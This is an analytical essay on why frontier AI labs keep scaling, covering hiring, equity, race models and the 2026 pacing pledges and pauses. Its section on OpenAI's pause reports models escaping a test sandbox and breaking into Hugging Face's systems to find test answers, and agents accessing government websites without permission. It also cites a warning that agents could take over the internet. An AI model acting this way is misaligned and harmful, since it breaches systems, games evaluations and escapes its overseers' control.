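Meta's 2025 hiring campaign put a price on some of these motives. After Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller companies for his new superintelligence lab. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, write that Meta's offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases billions. jhallard puts the packages in the tens of millions. None of these figures comes from a published contract, and the largest offers probably depended on many years of service or on Meta's share price.

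Zuckerberg tried to attract researchers by promising more compute per researcher than any rival. He said in July 2025 that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted to manage as few as possible and have the most GPUs.

This made access to chips a way to attract researchers, much like pay. A lab that buys less compute then makes its jobs less attractive, even if it has enough for its current models. But a lab can also raise compute per researcher by hiring fewer people. A team of 100 with 100,000 chips has 1,000 per person, ten times the figure for a lab of 3,000 people with 300,000 chips. Zuckerberg wanted a small team, so his promise didn't necessarily require Meta to own the most chips in the world.

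Expensive clusters also help to explain researchers' high pay. If one researcher could make a $38 billion data centre 1% more productive, that would be worth roughly $380 million, so even a nine-figure offer might make sense. In that case, the high pay was more a result of scale than a cause of it.

Meta hired well-known people, including Daniel Gross from Safe Superintelligence and Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines. But in early 2026 jhallard wrote that Meta still hadn't regained a position alongside the top American labs.

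Thinking Machines lost more staff in January 2026, when three members of its founding team returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman considered whether the three had left for larger computing clusters, and noted that start-ups may struggle to get enough GPUs. But start-ups with no customers can devote most of their compute to research. A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines staff said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and also mentioned frustration over the company's unclear product plans. The three would report to OpenAI's head of applications instead of its head of research, which suggests working on the largest training run was not their main aim.

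### Shares and the revolt of 2023

Employees who own shares gain when investors expect growth. Suppose an Anthropic employee held 0.001% of the company when it listed at about $1.5 trillion. The shares would be worth $15 million, but only $5.4 million if revenue stopped growing and the company's value fell to the $540 billion estimated earlier. The employee would have good reason to worry about a decision to slow down, although the shares would gain from any kind of growth, including growth from a cheaper model.

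The largest shareholders often set the company's direction. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Brockman, who makes the public case for OpenAI's compute, as one of the company's largest individual shareholders.

Wealth can make researchers cautious or bold. Tworek thinks researchers are now paid so much that they fear losing their jobs, so they avoid risky projects and choose short-term wins. jhallard thinks the most important researchers are rich enough to do what they like. They may be describing different people, since someone whose shares have not vested has more to lose than someone who has already sold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI dropped a holding period for new employees' shares. This probably helped it recruit, but could also free researchers to back unpopular ideas.

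Shares also affected what outsiders could learn. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. They could also lose the equity if they refused to sign. Altman said that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was embarrassed by it. Still, people who left because they disagreed with the company's direction had a strong reason to keep quiet, so the public record from those years may undercount them.

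The most dramatic show of staff power came in November 2023, when a revolt at OpenAI brought Altman back after the board fired him. The board had also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Senior researchers Pachocki and Szymon Sidor also left. A few days later, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, noted that the board had given staff no clear explanation. More than 700 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days of being fired.

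Many of those employees had been about to sell shares. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so even an employee who cared only about money had reason to sign. The sale went ahead after he came back.

An employee who didn't care about money might have signed too. Some trusted Altman, and others were angry that the board had put the company at risk without explaining why. Refusing also became harder as more people signed. Some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft, so the threat to move there may have been partly a bluff. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and had given him the news himself, but he publicly regretted his part in it and signed the letter. Fear that OpenAI would fall apart explains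 his signature better than a wish to sell shares.

Comparing people who had many shares to sell with people who had none would help to separate these motives, but nobody has published such a comparison. None of the motives was about compute, so although the revolt is good evidence that a lab's staff can defeat its board, it is poor evidence that they would do so to protect a training run, especially if the directors explained why they wanted to stop it.

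### Staff who want more caution

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Employees who stayed had also spoken up in a July 2026 statement on pacing.

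These cases show that people can work at a frontier lab without permanently adopting its outlook. But Coxon and Robinson are only two people out of thousands, and they objected to how the labs handled danger more than to the size of their models. Their departures may also have left behind colleagues who were more comfortable with the pace. If many people followed Bengio's advice, the labs would lose workers they need and find it harder to recruit, but the remaining staff would probably agree with one another even more.

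Amodei thinks that responsible people have more influence by joining a lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can reward labs for being cautious as well as for having chips.

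Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name a practice that spread in this way. He also published the essay eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market listing, when the company had a strong reason to present itself as a responsible employer. Anthropic's annual spending on compute has grown about ninetyfold since 2023, so buying less of it evidently wasn't among the practices that attracted recruits. Amodei accepts that his strategy works better when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A researcher who joins for the safety practices therefore still helps to build the next frontier model. A lab that slowed its scaling because candidates kept turning it down would be better evidence for his claim.

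## How much does competition between labs explain?

A leading lab can speed up the whole field only if other labs respond by copying it or trying to overtake it. Fear of rivals is older than most of the other pressures, since OpenAI's founders worried about Google before they thought they needed much compute.

Competition makes it hard to distinguish momentum from repeated choice. A lab that studies its rivals each year and decides to match them makes a new choice each time. But if each lab builds larger systems mainly because the others do, the industry can keep scaling even when every lab would prefer to stop. The industry then has momentum, even though each lab has a current reason to build.

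### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on how careful the winner was.

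A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is larger, skill matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

Suppose two labs compete, with µ = 1 and *e* = 1. Lab A has a capability of 0.8 and Lab B has 0.5, and both labs know this. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. B could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. B would take that chance because losing would give it nothing. A is secure only if it cuts its own safety level to 0.3, because B then can't win even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. In this example, A wins with a 70% risk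 of disaster.

If each lab knows only its own capability, a lab with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of labs. In this case, that is half its capability. If neither lab knows even its own capability, both choose µ/(*en*), or 0.5.

| What the labs know | Lab A's safety | Lab B's safety | Risk in this example | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
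|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.4 | 0.25 | 60% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 67% |

The race between labs becomes more dangerous when they know their own and each other's capabilities. A lab that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to take more risks to stay ahead.

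More labs usually raise the risk too. With five labs instead of two, the average risks rise to 80%, 83% and 83%. The exception is when labs know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak labs take risks, and a weak lab is less likely to win when there are more labs. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, the average risks for two labs fall to zero, 56% and 42%.

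The link between a lab's lead and its safety matters most for scale. If the leading lab can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, a cautious lab has a reason to want more capability than it would otherwise need. Its rival has a reason to catch up, which reduces the lead and therefore the precautions the leader can take. Both labs could buy more compute for sensible reasons and end up with the same risk as before.

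### Spending to keep up

In that model, chance decides each team's capability, so it can explain why teams rush but not how large a data centre they build. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), the economist Gordon Tullock modelled a contest in which competitors can improve their odds by spending more. Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $400 billion, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on compute.

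In equilibrium, each lab spends $100 billion. Each has an even chance of winning the prize, which gives it expected winnings of $200 billion and an expected profit of $100 billion. If both spent $50 billion, their odds would be the same and each would expect a profit of $150 billion. But if one lab spent only $50 billion, the other would do best by spending about $91 billion, so the lower spending doesn't last unless something enforces it.

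With *n* labs and a prize of *V*, each lab spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². If five labs competed instead of two, each would spend less ($64 billion), but their combined spending would rise from 50% to 80% of the prize.

In this example, compute only affects which lab wins the prize. In reality, labs also use compute to serve more users and make better products. Competition therefore explains only the part of a lab's spending that it would give up if its rivals gave up theirs, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

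### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to quantifying the effect of competition, though on speed rather than spending. It models three identical labs that divide their compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The labs start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. When they race, they put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 6% risk.

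In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ (0.075) sets how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π (one half) is the prize's share of the industry's value. The sum is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

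The share of the extra risk that the prize explains depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first removes the prize's reward for speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the prize explains only 39% of the gap. The average of the two results is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

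These figures show how strong competition would have to be to produce the race Gan assumes. He chose the value of κ that makes racing labs put half their compute into research, so the model isn't evidence that they do. Total compute in the model also doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, and revenue from customers doesn't count towards their payoffs. Those are large omissions for anyone asking why labs buy compute, because customers pay for most of it.

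Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a less gloomy result by letting two firms adjust their speed over time. Danger arises when the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger is low, but racing is no longer an equilibrium if it is high, because the leader would risk its own future profits and does better to pace itself, waiting for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

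Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm with hidden capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, information raises the risk because teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn only to compete harder. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model interact repeatedly, so they can use information to check on each other.

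A race can also continue when nobody expects to gain from it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. If so, the race could keep its momentum even without stubborn managers. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can make AI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety.

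Competition can even delay releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may release too early when the first mover has an advantage, but may also wait so that they can free-ride on what a rival learns from its experiments.

### Customers, a decisive lead and rival countries

Most race models assume that coming second is worth little. Whether that is true depends on what the labs are competing for.

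Labs compete for customers every day, and second place can be very profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built huge businesses while taking turns having the best model. A lab that loses customers this quarter can win them back with its next release. Like the computing contracts, this competition rewards revenue rather than size in itself.

Some people at the labs, however, expect that the first company to fully automate AI research will improve its systems so fast that nobody can catch up. If they are right, that capability would be decisive and the runner-up might get nothing, as in the 2013 model with *e* = 1.

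Governments compete too, mainly over military power and over which political system sets the rules for AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers, and argues that money and physical limits are the only constraints on either. The contest between states affects labs' access to chips, electricity and political help, though labs are not the main players in it. Amodei cites this contest as a reason not to stop development, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

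A simple example shows how much the decision to race depends on the value of second place. Two equally strong competitors can each wait or race. If only one races, its chance of finishing first rises from 50% to 70%, but whenever a racer wins, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A safe win is worth 1. The table gives one competitor's average payoff.

| Situation | If the runner-up gets 0 | If the runner-up gets 0.8 |
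|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| It races while the other waits | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Both race | 0.43 | 0.77 |

When the runner-up gets nothing, each competitor does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced, but when the runner-up gets 0.8, each does better by waiting, even if the other races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar two-country model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In that model, the loser's payoff also depends on the size of the winner's advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, so it doesn't affect either side's choice, and both race for fear of being second.

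The two papers therefore differ on whether one side's restraint makes everyone safer. Restraint makes very little difference if a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later, but it may matter a lot if the rival is a year behind or would slow down under less competitive pressure.

### Copying without racing

Labs can end up building the same things without racing each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become so alike. Governments and powerful partners can force a practice on all of them, professionals with the same training take the same ideas between employers, and organisations that can't tell what will work copy others that seem successful. Their example of copying was late nineteenth-century Japan, whose government modelled its courts, army and police on those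 of France and its navy and postal service on Britain's.

In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would copy others more when they were less sure which methods would achieve their goals. They thought early adopters of a practice usually want better results, but later ones may adopt it largely because respectable organisations are expected to have it.

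A racing lab wants to be ahead, so it would use a cheap method that its rivals had missed. An imitating lab wants a plan it can defend. If its $50 billion data centre turns out to be a mistake, its leaders can say that every serious competitor made the same one. The difference would show most clearly if rivals cut back. In Tullock's contest, a lab cuts its spending by only about 9% when its rival's spending halves, whereas an imitator would follow its rivals' cuts as readily as it had followed their increases.

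The leading labs have not all cut back together, so nobody has been able to test the effect of competition that way. They have, however, adopted one another's methods quickly. Within six months of OpenAI's first reasoning models, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic had all released their own. But OpenAI had already shown that the method worked, so this looks more like ordinary learning than copying a rival without evidence.

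The rush to build gigawatt data centres looks more like copying, because several companies committed to them before anyone knew whether such sites would be profitable. But Mark Zuckerberg said that moving too slowly would be worse for Meta than overspending, which suggests a competitive motive. Executives would rarely admit to copying, though, so their statements can't settle the question.

### After ChatGPT and DeepSeek

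Google's behaviour before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 helps distinguish the pressure to build large models from the pressure to release them. In April 2022, Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that used roughly eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. It had also built a chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public. After ChatGPT's release, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and in less than four months the company opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users.

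Google scaled up its models before a rival threatened its business, and released a chatbot only after one did. Rivalry between research groups may have helped to motivate PaLM, so this doesn't show that Google would have scaled up without rivals. But the timing suggests that competition for customers affected when Google released its work more than how large its models were.

OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 impressed reviewers. Sam Altman reportedly told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI's immediate response was to move people onto its main product, since a company can do that in a week, much faster than it can build a data centre.

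When DeepSeek's cheap model challenged other labs in January 2025, a lab that cared only about matching its rivals might have decided to spend less. But Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward and that compute mattered more than ever. Meta had just announced plans to spend $60–65 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, and in April it raised the range to $64–72 billion. Amodei argued that when a method makes AI cheaper, companies usually spend the savings on a more capable model.

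Amodei's argument is reasonable, and a racing lab would reach the same conclusion, because a cheaper method also helps its rivals. But a lab too committed to its plans to change them would have done the same. Labs had said they needed more compute after a rival's expensive success, and they said so again after a rival's cheap one. If no result from a competitor would lead a lab to buy less compute, competitors' results don't really determine how much it buys.

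### Releases and leads in 2026

Labs now release models much more often. OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then another 29 to reach GPT-5 and 13 to reach GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and eleven months later Mowshowitz named Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 as successors that people had disliked.

Version numbers are partly a marketing choice, and OpenAI released many models between the numbered versions. Shorter intervals between releases don't necessarily mean bigger systems, since reinforcement learning and AI research tools can also speed up releases. A lab under pressure from rivals may prefer several quick updates to one huge training run that ties up its chips for months.

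Labs' leads over one another are small and don't last. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the rating gap between the best and second-best models fell from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024 on a public ranking in which people choose between two anonymous answers. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others because its models had become less useful by comparison, and its growth slowed. By November, its model Fable 5.2 held the record on Epoch AI's index.

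Anthropic's bad quarter shows how quickly customers react when a lab falls behind, although a shortage of compute and a seasonal dip in use may also have contributed to it. But Anthropic still grew very fast that quarter and regained its lead within weeks, so the damage was milder than we would expect if the runner-up got nothing.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to measure. According to the same Stanford report, the best American model's lead in user ratings shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts American models "at least several months" ahead but warns that such estimates are uncertain. It also cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

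China has few chips of its own, yet its labs are only several months behind American ones. The gap would probably be larger if compute decided the race. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese labs' talent, loopholes that let them use American chips, and distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). It wants the US government to close the loopholes and stop the distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially, so its account deserves some caution. But if it is right about distillation, competitors soon get some of what a lab gains from a larger system, which makes it less worthwhile to build one merely to be ahead.

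In its paper, Anthropic also objects to the word "race", because it implies a finish line after which one country has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. If that is right, the winner-take-all models exaggerate the pressure to hurry, at least between countries. Anthropic still warns that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

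### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus describes a much more decisive contest. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI in a self-reinforcing cycle. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Companies use a prospectus to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so such a statement can make a risk sound more certain than managers believe it is. On the other hand, Mowshowitz found that the S-1 plays down the dangers of AI and tries to make Anthropic look like a normal company. A plan that depends on self-improving AI undermines that effort, so the company is more likely to mean it.

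A lab that expects to lose without automated research has to buy the compute for it, even if its customers are satisfied. Anthropic argues similarly in its policy paper that a country's advantage in compute leads to better algorithms and then to a lasting lead. Every lab that believes a compute advantage works this way has a reason to build more as soon as it can, and doing so gives its rivals the same reason.

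So far, using AI to speed up research does not seem to have given any lab a lasting lead. METR thinks AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress, yet Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI while METR was studying it. Either the effect is still too weak to produce a lasting lead, or several labs benefit from it at once. Anthropic's public position is also based on the assumption that it can't leave the competition on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms.

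### Is the race an excuse?

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race with China is valuable to American AI companies. Since the mid-2010s, it says, people acting for the industry have used such talk mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill. The argument is that China will win unless American companies move fast, which makes any rule that slows them down look like a threat to the country.

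According to the AI Now Institute, the same talk has more recently brought direct support, including public investment, subsidies and export controls that hold back foreign rivals. OpenAI has argued that the right to train on copyrighted work is a matter of national security, and has threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government doesn't help it enough. In 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion programme for AI "gigafactories", and France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges.

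This criticism is strongest when applied to scale. Cheap land, fast permits and protection from foreign competitors all make a large data centre easier to build, whether or not China is close behind. Talk of a race can therefore increase scaling even if the race itself is weak. It may also help companies become so important to the state that no government would let them fail.

But the arms race claim may be true even though it is convenient for the industry. The AI Now Institute itself calls the arms race a double-edged sword for the industry, because export controls have closed a huge market to Nvidia and upset Oracle. This doesn't rule out self-interest among the labs, which buy chips and gain when their Chinese competitors can't. But the controls do show that governments took the idea seriously enough to hurt some of the companies that had profited from it.

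Companies' attitude to rules is another test of whether competition drives them or merely gives them an excuse. A company using the race as an excuse would oppose any rule that slowed it down, while one caught in a real race might welcome a rule that also bound its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita made this point to the University of Chicago, adding that such support may be self-interested, because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Leaders of several labs have called for a coordinated slowdown, but the industry has fought many specific laws. Companies seem both to face real competition and to use it as an excuse, and sometimes the same company does both.

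### When believing in a race is enough

Exaggerated beliefs about a race can still change what people do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the level of danger is intermediate, a firm that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race, which gives the rival a good reason to race too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that governments face a harder choice between safety and progress if they *believe* other countries are not taking similar precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

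*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little experimental support. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end, and falling behind drove people to choose the unsafe option. But neither the planned comparison between levels of risk nor the effect of people's attitudes to risk came out as the researchers expected. Volunteers in a game also have much less to lose than a company does. Still, the finding suggests that a lab's sense of its position may affect its behaviour more than the size of the danger does.

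The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a race that one side had largely imagined. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the claim in his 1960 presidential campaign. By late 1961, American intelligence had learned from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only a few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun a large build-up of its own, so the Americans could now point to a real rival.

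## What happened when labs slowed down or scaled less?

A lab that tries to slow down should find out which pressures are real. If investors are forcing it to build, they are likely to punish it for waiting. If rivals are forcing it, it is likely to lose ground, or to give up the attempt for fear of doing so. If it keeps building only out of habit, it can probably stop without much harm once its leaders decide to. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried some form of restraint in 2026, after Anthropic had weakened its main promise to hold back.

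### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set security and testing standards for each level. Anthropic would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, and resume once the safeguards caught up. The policy allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe.

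Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might now lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its models would add little to the total risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. It would still delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

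Jared Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace. It also gave reasons unrelated to rivals: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

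Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The criticism lasted into November, when a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The organisers cited the dropped promise.

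Anthropic's change of policy is some of the best documentary evidence that competition weakens restraint, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. But it had never announced a pause under the old policy, so it gave up a promise to pause rather than an established practice of pausing. It had kept that promise while models were too weak to require a pause.

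### What 1,171 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the labs might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

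AI staff signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories later rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

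The signers included people who decide what the labs build, such as Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They described something like the trap in the race models, where each competitor would prefer a slower race but won't slow down first. This suggests that habit or a shared faith in scale isn't the main force, since we would then expect the people making these decisions to deny that there was a problem. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

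That account is also convenient for the labs because it makes the government responsible for the next step. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but said he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

An accident had already given OpenAI a reason to slow down. In July, its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had also found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking ability.

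On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The following month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of the largest training run on public record.

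Safety measures may increase a lab's need for compute. According to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored. At that rate, a training run that used 100,000 chips to generate the model's attempts would need about 20,000 more to monitor them. Labs that adopt such safeguards can slow their models' progress while buying more chips.

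OpenAI also slowed down when its investors wanted it to speed up. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was so far behind Anthropic, which had taken in over $11.5 billion. Their disappointment evidently didn't prevent a two-week pause, but they might have reacted differently if it had lasted two years.

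Sceptics online suggested that a lab could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, because a pause for safety looks much like a pause to fix a failed run. In this case OpenAI had a public accident to explain, which makes the safety reason more credible.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind that September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

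In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
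3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The other two need rivals or governments to agree, and the second is legally awkward because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. Competition law was written to stop companies from colluding against customers, but it could also keep labs racing when they would rather slow down.

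Altman agreed within a day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slower development (The News International, *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny*, 2026), so he wasn't simply copying a rival. He also accepted that there would be a downside (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

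The replies showed that the heads of competing labs could agree in public, but mostly on the first step, which would let evaluators work inside a lab and report what it does without slowing it down. The second step would limit how fast a lab moves, and neither Altman nor Musk proposed a limit.

OpenAI did act alone again soon afterwards. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

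In October, Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed for a common rule. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January.

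Anthropic continued other work during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Customers kept access to every current Claude model, including two released on 9 November.

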